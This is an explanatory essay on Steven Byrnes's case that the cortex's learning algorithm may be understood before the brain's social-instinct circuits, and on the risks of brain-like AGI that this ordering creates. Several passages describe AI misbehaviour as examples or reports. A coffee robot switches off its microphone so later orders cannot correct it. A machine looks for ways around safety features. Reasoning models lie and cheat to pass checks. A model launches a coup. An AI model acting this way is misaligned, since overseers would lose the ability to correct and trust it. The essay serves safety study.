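# Reverse-Engineering Cortical Learning Before Understanding the Brain's Innate Drive Circuits

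## The cortex, the hypothalamus and the idea of brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could handle unfamiliar problems as people and human societies do. It could work out what is going on, make plans, replace the plans that fail, and in time invent new science or build a company from nothing. Brain-like AGI would do this using the same principles of learning and thinking as the human brain, whether its builders copied those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently. It would not have to simulate anyone's brain neuron by neuron or have human motives. A machine could in principle learn and reason much as people do without caring about anything that people care about.

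Some researchers think the brain's cortex runs a general learning procedure that theorists could work out fairly soon, while the circuits behind compassion or guilt, which sit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, will take far longer to decipher. They worry that somebody could therefore build a capable machine before anyone knows how to give it humanlike motives. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

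### The parts of the brain

The cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick that covers both hemispheres of the human brain and makes up most of its visible surface. Perception, language, planning and voluntary movement all depend on it. The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, is the curled inner edge of the same sheet. The striatum, deep in each hemisphere, helps to select actions and form habits. The amygdala, near the hippocampus, is best known for its part in fear. The cerebellum, at the back of the head below the hemispheres, helps to coordinate movement.

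The hypothalamus is about the size of an almond and sits at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. Groups of its cells regulate hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and researchers have found others in rodents that control aggression and parenting. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes. Its upper end, the midbrain, contains the superior colliculus, which receives signals directly from the eyes, and many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical with a central role in learning from reward.

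### Reward and learning

A program can learn chess by playing, starting with random moves. After each game it receives a number, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts its internal settings to make the kinds of move that led to high numbers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the rule that sets the number is the reward function. If we flip the sign, so that a loss gives +1 and a win gives −1, but keep the same rules of chess, learning procedure and hardware, the program becomes an expert at losing after enough practice. It can manoeuvre a reluctant opponent into checkmating it. If R is the original reward, the first program is trained to maximize the expected value of R and the second to minimize it.

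A third setting is a reward function that always returns 0. Byrnes (2026) points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, would then produce random outputs forever. So even a good learning procedure does not supply a goal.

MuZero is also an example of model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based program predicts the result of each available action ("if the rook takes the knight, the queen takes the rook") and uses those predictions to plan. A program that plays to win and one that plays to lose could use the same knowledge of how the pieces move, although their experience would come from different positions.

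Byrnes holds that the human brain runs a variety of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. On this account, the brain's reward function is made up of innate drives, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. The social instincts are the innate drives behind compassion, guilt, love, status-seeking, a sense of fairness and similar motives. Innate drives differ from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which arise when the drives act on concepts a person has learned. Anyone who programmed a brain-like AGI would have to put something in what Byrnes calls the "reward function slot", and the learning code would not determine what.

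### Learning from scratch

A system learns from scratch if it starts with random or empty contents and becomes useful only through experience within one lifetime. Byrnes (2022, revised 2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, gives a randomly initialized neural network and a blank flash drive as examples. He hypothesizes that the whole cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not.

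Even if the cortex learns from scratch, the genome still has to supply the rules for changing connections and for turning inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. This makes learning from scratch different from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, and none of what the genome supplies need be simple. Byrnes would count a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places as learning from scratch, provided that each began without content, though he doubts that the real cortex is like that. The claim that cortical learning is simple therefore needs its own evidence.

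Learning from scratch also doesn't cover every lasting change in the brain. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. The circuit changes with experience, but it works like a counter, with perhaps one adjustable quantity. No amount of training would turn it into a model of the world.

Byrnes (2022, revised 2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, calls the two groups of regions the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, and he estimates that it makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits, which are mostly fixed by the genome, send reward and other control signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex can therefore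 run similar algorithms even though the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person learns to seek status.

The percentages are rough, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain and the cerebellum about 10%, for a total of about 90%, very near the threshold Byrnes quotes. His earlier estimate was 96%, which he lowered in 2024 after excluding the pallidum and the thalamus, a relay station at the centre of the brain.

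If the hypothesis is right, anything useful a newborn does before it has learned must come from the steering subsystem. Byrnes finds support in a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually, during the first year and later. He also admits that such evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

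It is unclear how many neuroscientists agree, since few have put the question in these terms. Byrnes lists the modeller Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, the closest match to his own view. The book draws a boundary between "soft-wired" and "hard-wired" domains. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who expect the cortex to contain specialised innate machinery, would probably reject Byrnes's view.

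### How the division differs from the triune brain

This account of the brain may remind readers of the "lizard brain", a phrase from the triune brain theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan invented and popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory wrongly held that evolution added three layers one after another: a reptilian core, a limbic system for emotion, and a neocortex for intelligence. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three.

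Byrnes concedes the family resemblance, and writers such as Jeff Hawkins have told a two-part story in the language of "old brain" and "new brain". But Byrnes sorts regions by how they come by their contents and not by their supposed age, which puts the boundary somewhere else:

| Region | Triune brain | Byrnes's division |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic system | Learning |
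| Amygdala | Limbic system | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian brain | Learning |
| Brainstem | Reptilian brain | Steering |

Byrnes holds that both subsystems are ancient and have grown more elaborate over time, but he thinks the learning subsystem had to become enormous before intelligence like ours could appear. He notes that the telencephalon, a division of the brain that mostly overlaps with cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The trend fits his view, but four species are too few to show which of the many differences between frogs and people explain human intelligence.

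### Why an innate reaction needs its own senses

Laboratory mice run for shelter or freeze when a dark disk expands on a screen above them. Yilmaz and Meister developed this "looming test" to imitate a diving bird of prey, according to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024). The reaction is tuned to the part of the sky where hawks appear. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice fled to a refuge in 42 of 56 trials when the disk was overhead, after a median delay of 0.45 seconds, compared with 36 of 68 trials and 1.79 seconds when it was on a side screen.

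If the trigger for a mouse's innate escape from an approaching bird were in the visual cortex, the genome could not wire it to the escape circuit. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so it begins with no neurons that represent an approaching bird. It may acquire some as the mouse sees more of the world, but they will be different neurons in each mouse, and the genome cannot specify in advance where they will be. Byrnes concludes that an innate reaction to a sight needs a second visual system whose wiring does not depend on learning. On his argument, each system does a job that the other cannot, whereas David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats the brain's doubled sensory processing as clumsy design.

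In the mouse, the second system is the superior colliculus. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a 2016 review, reports that damage to it impairs defensive reactions, and that mice can respond to a looming shape within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces escape and freezing to two groups of neurons in the colliculus with separate onward pathways. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024) reports that mice whose primary visual cortex had been removed became worse at telling one place from another but feared heights as much as before.

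The separation is only partial. Several areas of cortex send signals down to the colliculus and adjust the escape, according to the pathway summary in *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* (2025). Experience also changes the reaction. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025), it faded when the disk kept appearing without harm, and it returned after researchers paired the disk with a shock. A group of hippocampal neurons was necessary for the learned fear but not the innate fear, much as we would expect from the two-part picture.

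An innate behavior need not be present at birth. Mice open their eyes at about two weeks, but in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022), sixteen-day-old pups froze or startled at the disk without running for shelter, and escapes became common only between days 21 and 28. This delay is consistent with a circuit that needs time to mature, though experience may also contribute.

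The argument about birds makes human social emotions harder to explain. If the steering subsystem cannot tap the cortex's concepts directly, it has no way to detect a colleague, yet people feel shame when they blunder in front of one they admire. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Byrnes's answer, which relies on what he calls Thought Assessors. These are trainable predictors, probably in the striatum, that take in activity from the learning subsystem and learn to forecast what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh at tickling, which is a touch of danger in a safe setting. A predictor trained on many such moments could later respond to a joke. The proposal is specific enough to investigate, but nobody has fully worked it out in either biology or code.

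### Using a reward and computing one

How a reward signal changes what an animal learns and how the brain computes that signal are separate research questions, but they are easy to confuse.

Neuroscience has made real progress on the use of rewards. Some dopamine neurons respond much as reward-prediction errors would in a standard learning algorithm. Leaving out any discount for delay, that error is

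δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the learner's estimate of how much reward lies ahead. If a young songbird expects a note worth 0.6, sings one worth 0.9, and nothing further hangs on it, the error is +0.3 and the bird becomes more likely to sing the note that way again. The formula takes r as given. It contains no hint of why that note was worth 0.9.

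Song learning in birds is one of the best-studied cases of reinforcement learning in animals, yet the reward's effect is clearer than its source. Researchers have recorded dopamine neurons that respond to whether a note came out better or worse, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. According to Asterisk, the bird compares each note with a stored memory of an older bird's song. Byrnes is more cautious and leaves open whether the standard is innate, learned from adults, or something else.

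One way to look for the source is to trace the wiring backwards from the dopamine neurons. This requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Researchers have a complete connectome for the fruit fly. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which serve different compartments of its main learning centre, so even an insect seems to use many teaching signals rather than a single score for good and bad.

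### What it would mean to reverse-engineer each subsystem

For the learning subsystem, the main target is the cortical learning algorithm, the general procedure by which the cortex builds its models of the world, as distinct from what any one cortex has learned. Machine-learning engineers can write the code that trains an image classifier without being able to explain what each of its millions of trained parameters does. Likewise, someone could recover the cortex's learning procedure without knowing how a particular adult composes a speech. Success would mean writing a program that starts with no knowledge and, given experience and suitable signals, comes to understand its surroundings by the same means as a person.

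The steering subsystem, by contrast, has to be reverse-engineered rule by rule, because knowing one rule helps little with the next. Byrnes compares its contents to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires. When an animal is underfed, the subsystem's circuits produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, lower fertility and dull pain. Another rule covers which muscles to contract to vomit.

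Which innate drives a developer needs to reproduce depends on what they want to build. For a machine that only has to be capable, Byrnes suspects it would be enough to include a curiosity drive, perhaps an attraction to human speech and activity, and some signals that help organise the learning subsystem. He leaves out the social instincts because high-functioning sociopaths appear to lack some of them and are clearly intelligent. A developer who wanted a machine with humanlike motives would also need the social instincts, and would have to find out how the brain computes them or devise a substitute.

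## The case that the cortex will be understood first

Byrnes thinks developers will probably be able to build the merely capable machine first. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), a post on whether better maps of the brain's wiring would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, he imagines people who have algorithms good enough for AGI but don't know how to add a drive to be compassionate, though they want to. He calls this outcome likely in the abstract of his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*.

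### The argument

We can set out his reasoning as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cortex learns by much the same procedure throughout, and theorists could work out that procedure without first tracing its wiring in detail.
2. Human innate drives depend on hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which researchers have to work out one at a time.
3. The researchers with a gift for algorithms mostly study the cortex and the other learning areas.
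4. Someone who wants to build a capable machine needs only a small part of the steering subsystem, and the social instincts are not in that part.
5. Capable brain-like AGI can therefore arrive before anyone knows how the social instincts work.

Researchers can already check how uniform the cortex is, how many drive circuits there are and what interests neuroscientists. The claim that theory will explain the cortex before slower methods explain the drives is a forecast, and so is the claim about what a builder needs. Psychologists can study people who lack some of the usual social instincts, but there is no brain-like AGI on which to test the second claim.

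Even if all four premises are true, they show only that capability *can* come first. Byrnes's claim that this is "likely" also requires that neuroscientists keep dividing their effort roughly as they do today, and that nobody finds a shortcut to understanding the social instincts.

The argument also assumes that somebody will build brain-like AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) expects this because he believes that the cortical learning algorithm is the main source of human intelligence, that it is more powerful than large language models, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar. He guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI as he defines it, though he says it is hard to be certain. He acknowledged that they were still improving when he wrote this, and they improved a great deal during 2026. Whether or not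 his guess is right, he argues that safety researchers should prepare for several kinds of algorithm, since nobody knows which kind the first AGI will use, and he thinks the brain-like kind gets far less attention than it should.

### Getting at the cortex through theory

Nobody yet knows what the cortical learning algorithm is. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that each area of cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model basically predicts the next word from the words before it. An area of cortex that worked as Marblestone suggests could just as easily fill a gap in the middle of a sentence or guess a sound from a sight. It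 could also predict what the innate parts of the brain are about to do, such as tense a muscle.

The idea may be wrong, but it fits in a sentence, and programmers can test ideas like it without waiting for a brain map. Marblestone thinks many of the best theories in computational neuroscience began this way, with AI researchers finding a method that worked and neuroscientists then looking for it in the brain. One example he gives is temporal-difference learning, the source of the prediction-error formula for dopamine, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed independently of brain research. Marblestone also points to image-recognition networks that learned from ordinary photographs but predict activity in the brain's visual system better than rival models do.

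Work on the cortex has an advantage over work on the drive circuits because engineers who know nothing about the brain may discover the cortex's learning procedure while trying to make their programs perform better. They are much less likely to discover the rule that makes people feel guilty.

Byrnes adds that a builder can ignore most of what makes the brain hard to understand. Some people live independently and make plans without a cerebellum or with only one cortical hemisphere, so a builder may not need every part. Much of the machinery inside a neuron may also be irrelevant. If a learning rule requires a cell to rescale all its incoming connections together, a computer can change a list of numbers, whereas the cell may have to send chemical messages to its nucleus and back. Marblestone suspects that much of a cell's complexity is of this sort and adds little to the algorithm.

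Some neuroscientists would reject this whole approach. Marblestone mentions György Buzsáki, whose book *The Brain from the Inside Out* argues that the concepts of psychology and AI are inventions, and that researchers should start from the brain and identify its own basic operations. If Buzsáki is right, theorists have no shortcut, and the cortex could take as long to understand as the hypothalamus. Marblestone would fund both approaches. He guesses that describing the brain in terms borrowed from AI will more or less work, but says nobody can yet tell whether the cortex uses anything like backpropagation, the standard method for deciding how each connection in an artificial network should change. The first premise is therefore stronger as a claim about how theorists could proceed than as a claim about how soon they will succeed.

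### Why the drives get less attention

Byrnes says that almost 100% of the best researchers with a knack for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. This is his impression from reading a great many papers, and he offers no count. He acknowledges that these researchers also study the brainstem, but only the few spots that connect directly to the learning areas. Examples are the inferior olive, which sends signals to the cerebellum, and two groups of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Their work therefore mostly addresses how the brain uses a reward, and seldom how it computes one.

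Byrnes thinks most hypothalamic circuits go unmeasured unless they matter for a well-studied disease. Researchers have abundant data on hunger circuits, for instance, because they are relevant to obesity, but there is no comparable medical demand for mapping the circuits behind the desire for revenge.

In his talk abstract, Byrnes asks what reward function, together with life experience, would make someone want revenge or want to spend time with the popular crowd. He had no good answers at the time. He expected the correct answers to be far more convoluted than anything in the literature, because they would have to cover both the innate circuit and its link to learned concepts.

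Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, sees a similar imbalance in AI. He argues that engineers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored what signals a system should learn from. He expects that testing Byrnes's detailed proposals about the brain would take very large mapping projects, new research groups, and more than a few years. Byrnes thinks cheap connectomes would help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding cortical learning. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes mapping the mammalian brain partly to make AI safer.

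These habits are easier to change than the anatomy. If a few dozen of the right researchers switched to studying the hypothalamus, the claim about who studies what could become false within a few years, though the number of circuits would stay the same. Byrnes makes the argument partly in the hope of causing that change, so his forecast describes what happens if nobody acts on the argument.

### What a builder would have to include

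*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, in its January 2026 revision, sorts everything that could go into an AGI's steering subsystem into three kinds:

| Kind of ingredient | Possible examples | Do capable people have it? | Would developers include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people and speech; signals that help organise the learning areas | Yes, by definition | Yes |
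| The remaining human drives | Social instincts; disgust; awe; fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to add them |
| Newly invented drives | Raising a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Byrnes puts a question mark after each example in the top row because he does not know exactly which drives intelligence requires. He expects some to matter mainly at the start of learning. A machine trying to invent a solar cell will look for new information without an innate curiosity drive if it has learned from experience that new information helps, but a machine that knows nothing needs something to push it to explore. Curiosity alone might push it in a useless direction, such as finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, so he thinks a builder may also need to draw its attention to people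 and technology.

The argument depends on the social instincts belonging in the middle row. Besides high-functioning sociopaths, Byrnes points to people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. He says that all of them have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ widely. He finds it very hard to believe that any part of those instincts is essential, and even doubts whether they help.

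These cases show that people can do without particular social instincts, but they are weaker evidence that a learner could do without all of them. Each of these people grew up with most of the human steering subsystem, and Byrnes thinks sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. A child with no innate interest in other people might not learn to speak. Byrnes partly addresses this risk by listing attention to people and speech among the ingredients a builder may need.

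The same cases support Byrnes's claim about ethics more strongly. A sociopath can correctly answer questions about what is fair or honourable and still not care. Byrnes concludes that an agent with no innate drive that could give rise to a wish to act ethically will not develop that wish by becoming more intelligent. It might behave well to win allies, but only for as long as it needed them.

Marblestone described the worry to Patel while, in his words, channeling Byrnes. He said a steering subsystem needs "way less" to produce something smart than to produce humanlike social instincts and ethics. He thinks people can probably build very powerful model-based reinforcement learners without most of the human reward function. Language models are part of his evidence, since they learned language without eye contact or the rest of a human infant's social life. Patel objected that a machine able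 to learn physics and build spaceships would need drives such as curiosity. Marblestone agreed and added interest in other people to the list, but he called the requirement pretty minimal. He thought it might be smaller still for a system that started out as a language model.

Marblestone has another hunch that is in tension with this. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected training signals, and that evolution gave the brain many specialised ones, which switch on at different ages and in different areas to give the cortex a kind of curriculum. If that curriculum is why people learn so much from so little experience, a builder who left most of it out might get a slow or mediocre learner. The builder would then have to understand much more of the steering subsystem before reaching AGI, and might learn something about the social instincts along the way. The two views are compatible if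 enough data can make up for a missing curriculum, as it seems to have done for language models, but it is an open question whether it would do so for a brain-like learner.

As the bottom row of the table shows, developers wouldn't have to wait for the neuroscience, because they can write a reward for a rising bank balance in a few lines of code. Byrnes therefore expects them to combine the learning subsystem with the essential drives and whatever invented reward suits the task. He expects them to start scrambling to work out altruism only after the machine is running.

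### How soon it might happen

Byrnes does not think the essential drives will be very hard to supply. Curiosity already has a substantial literature in psychology and machine learning. A drive to attend to human speech needs only a classifier that can tell with reasonable accuracy whether a sound is speech, which he calls trivial with today's tools. A competent researcher might get the whole set right after a couple of tries. But Byrnes adds that it might be extremely hard, and that we should remain uncertain for now.

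He thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning subsystem within a decade or two, though it could take longer. Once someone has a complete algorithm, he expects debugging, scaling up and training to add only a couple of years. When forced to be specific, he puts superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years from January 2026, or between 2031 and 2051, though he says it could take more than 25 years or fewer than 5.

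That range is Byrnes's personal judgement, not the output of a model. It also covers only the cortex, so it doesn't show how much later the social instincts will be understood. Marblestone comes closer to comparing the two. He told Patel that his timeline for transformative AI might be about ten years, though he had no strong opinion on whether language models could get there. Asked whether neuroscientists could have connectomes and a basic understanding of the steering subsystem in that time, he said it would take a really big push. On his estimates, transformative AI will arrive before the drives are understood unless somebody makes a special effort.

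### Why Byrnes wants the reverse order and a long gap

We can write the race in symbols. Let C be the year in which someone works out cortical learning, A the year in which someone gets the essential drives working, and S the year in which someone understands the social instincts. If the remaining engineering takes e years, brain-like AGI becomes possible in the year

max(C, A) + e.

Byrnes worries that S will be later than this. With the invented values C = 2036, A = 2030, e = 2 and S = 2050, developers could have AGI in 2038 but would not know how to give it humanlike social drives until twelve years later. Getting the essential drives earlier would change nothing, because in this example the date of AGI depends on when the cortex is understood. Delaying that understanding by ten years would cut the gap to two years. Bringing S forward to 2035 would give developers the knowledge of social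 drives three years before AGI.

Byrnes doubts that developers would get the chance to study the social instincts after building an AGI, with or without its help. With weak systems, developers can try an obvious reward function, switch the program off when it misbehaves, and try another. He expects this cycle to stop working as systems approach and pass human ability, and to fail catastrophically when it does. There may be little time between the first AGI and an irreversible accident. If the circuits for compassion are very complicated, developers who start late might not work them out in time.

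He would like the two discoveries to come in the right order and with a very long gap between them, and his own experience suggests why. In 2024 he published a sketch of how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work in the brain, which he regarded as huge progress after years of effort. He spent 2025 trying to turn it into a way of making AGI safe, and found this much harder than the neuroscience. At the end of the year he had two rough plans, both with severe problems that he was not sure anyone could solve. This is one person's experience with an untested theory, but it shows that an account of how people come to be kind may still be a long way from a reward function a programmer can use.

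Byrnes also wants cortical understanding to come late in calendar time. If neuroscientists explained the social instincts in 2028 and the cortex in 2030, the order would be right, but after two years of engineering the machine could arrive in 2032, leaving four years to turn knowledge of the social instincts into something safe. A later date gives researchers more time for every part of the safety problem, including the parts unrelated to social drives, and Byrnes thinks this outweighs the other considerations.

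Byrnes also considers other effects of a delay. It makes AGI more likely to come from some unrelated line of AI research, but this doesn't much affect his view of whether delay is good. International rivalry and computer security could improve or get worse. Every extra year carries some risk of an engineered pandemic. Chips will presumably become better and cheaper, so a learning algorithm discovered later would have more hardware available to run it. This could count against delay, but less so if Byrnes is right in his guess that the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AGIs by the time the first one exists.

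## Views on which the order matters little

Byrnes worries that someone will copy or reinvent the cortex and attach a reward function without knowing how to make that function humanlike. People who dismiss the worry usually reject part of this scenario. Jeff Hawkins expects engineers to copy the cortex but thinks the copy will be harmless. Many AI researchers expect AGI to come from language models, which would make brain circuits irrelevant. Some psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that the brain works as Byrnes describes.

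### Hawkins and the map

Hawkins started the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain theory. He holds that the neocortex, the part of the cortex that does most of our thinking, consists of about 150,000 nearly identical columns. In his theory, each column learns models of objects by moving a sensor over them, as a fingertip moves over a cup, and the columns then vote on what they are sensing. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, software based on these principles. The project's director, Viviane Clay, says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281* (2025) that Monty can learn an object from 14 views and then recognize it from new angles. It could not yet manipulate objects or handle abstract ideas.

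Hawkins agrees with Byrnes that engineers can copy the cortex without first understanding the rest of the brain. But in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the neocortex to a map, which rescuers and raiders can both use and which has no goals of its own. He argues that a machine could run out of control only if it obeyed its first order, ignored all later ones, and commanded enough of the world's resources to prevent people from stopping it. He sees no reason for engineers to design such a machine, and he expects them to add safety features comparable to automatic braking in cars.

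Byrnes agrees that a cortex by itself has no goals, but he points out that nobody plans to build one by itself. Hawkins wants robots to build settlements on Mars, not lie around in the sun. In Hawkins's account of motivation, the neocortex suggests crossing a field where tigers live, and older parts of the brain reject the plan. An engineer who builds the Mars robot has to write something that can reject plans in the same way.

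Byrnes uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how this could go wrong. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will change the order to tea. The robot's expected reward is 0.8 if it keeps listening and 1 if it switches off its microphone. A robot that plans well enough to compare these options will switch off the microphone, although nobody programmed it to ignore later orders.

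Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to reliably reward something subtler, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise, though a sensible engineer would try. Simple code can only approximate what the engineer wants, and a judge of the machine's behavior that was intelligent enough to understand the situation would need motives of its own. He accepts that the judge could be a trained network that recognizes patterns without having goals, but someone would then have to find training examples that taught it the right distinction. Safety features face a similar difficulty because an intelligent machine, unlike a car, might look for ways around them.

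Hawkins's position is much stronger if the builder leaves out reward and uses the map only to answer questions. Byrnes was drawn to this idea for a month or two. He gave it up partly because he expects people to want machines that act, and partly because he came to think a system without rewards would be less competent. People learn which approaches to a problem tend to work, and he thinks this kind of learning needs a reward. Language models give some support to each side. They acquired a great deal of ability from prediction alone, but developers then used reinforcement learning to make them better at hard problems.

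On The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins said that someone has to embed the cortex in a larger system and assign it goals, and added, "We have to be careful of that part." He and Byrnes therefore differ mainly over how difficult it is to be careful. In the forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a user, markellingsen, raised the subject of ethics. Clay replied that the question sounded like asking whether a map has ethics, and that what people do with Monty's models is up to them. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a talk about the year ahead, Hawkins set out plans to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities, but the talk's outline has no heading for choosing safe goals.

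If choosing goals is easy, Hawkins is right and the order of discovery matters little. If it is hard, his project is an example of what Byrnes fears, because its members are trying to understand the cortex and leaving the goals to whoever uses the result.

### Language models and imitation

Many AI researchers think the first AGI will be a language model or a descendant of one. Such a model learns to continue human writing and picks up some human manners and scruples from it. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* went back to Byrnes after using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly and open to correction. On this view, developers can get humanlike conduct without learning anything about the hypothalamus.

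Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that today's models generally seem nice and that their niceness is probably genuine. He attributes it to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and so comes to do what it observes. For example, if the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context.

He argues that brains have no such mechanism. A child who hears a word can learn to predict its sound, but saying it requires sending commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People imitate only when they want to. Whether we take up skateboarding, for example, may depend on whether we admire or despise someone who does it. A brain-like AGI without social drives could watch Ahmed queue for ice cream and learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already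 wanted some. It could learn, in the same detached way, what makes Ahmed trust people.

Byrnes estimates that imitation is 99% of the explanation when a current language model does something skilful. He illustrates this with invented odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%, which is slightly below his estimate. Counting doublings understates how much the last stage matters to a user, because that stage raises the success rate from 1% to 30%.

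Byrnes expects language models to behave less well as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training. Training on ratings favours answers that look nice, and cannot distinguish a model that will stay nice from one that will turn on people when it gets the chance. Training on checkable answers favours whatever passes the check, which can include cheating. A commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) sees reinforcement learning more favourably, holding that pretraining supplies many possible behaviours and that reinforcement learning is mainly what selects the good ones. On both views, the choice of reward matters for language models too, even if nobody copies it from a brain.

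Others hope developers can preserve a model's character by repeating its character training as it learns. Byrnes doubts this would work indefinitely. He thinks character training succeeds because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behavior. The further a model moves from what it learned in pretraining, the less reason there is to expect that link to hold.

Byrnes's evidence that models already behave worse is weak. He relies partly on reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. Some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, and he presumes that developers will fix them. The reports don't show how much of the bad behavior came from these bugs and how much from reinforcement learning itself. Byrnes doesn't know whether better training could make models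 more competent without making them behave worse.

### Whether language models will stop short

The imitation argument removes the worry only if language models reach AGI first. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) said he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. He still held this view in December 2025, when he joked in *My AGI safety research* that the plateau would come "any day now".

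Scores on practical work are one way to check for a levelling-off. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Language models have improved a great deal since then, which counts against Byrnes's original guess.

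Byrnes changed the claim in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where he regretted using the word "plateau". He gave the example of chess programs, which keep getting better but will never take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at the things that matter most.

The ability Byrnes has in mind is open-ended learning. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent whole new sciences, each built on the last, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC, but he thinks language models as we know them could not. Freelance projects don't test this ability, because each one is separate and has a client who says what they want.

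A model could keep notes on its discoveries, but Byrnes doubts that would be enough. He imagines people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it in relay, with one hour each. He argues that nobody would have time to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them, however good the notes were. If a model instead kept adjusting its own settings as it learned, something would have to determine which new ideas were worth keeping, and he expects this selection to gradually replace what the model had learned from human writing. Nobody can run a test that lasts thousands of years, so his revised claim would be easier to judge if he named a smaller task he expects language models to keep failing.

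If language models become AGI, its arrival would not depend on when someone understands the cortex, and the race between the two kinds of neuroscience would lose most of its importance. If they stop short, they could make the race worse by speeding up research on cortical learning more than research on innate drives. Byrnes expects them to be useful tools for the people who discover the next kind of AI. A model that writes code can help test ideas about cortical learning in software, whereas research on the circuits behind guilt still needs animals, microscopes and time. Further progress in language models therefore makes it more likely that the worry is about the wrong kind of AI, but it could also help someone understand the cortex sooner.

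A language model also does not need to be the most powerful kind of AI to be dangerous. A commenter on the 2023 post shares the doubts it raises about language models, but concedes that they might still be powerful enough to launch a successful coup against humanity.

### Doubts about the picture of the brain

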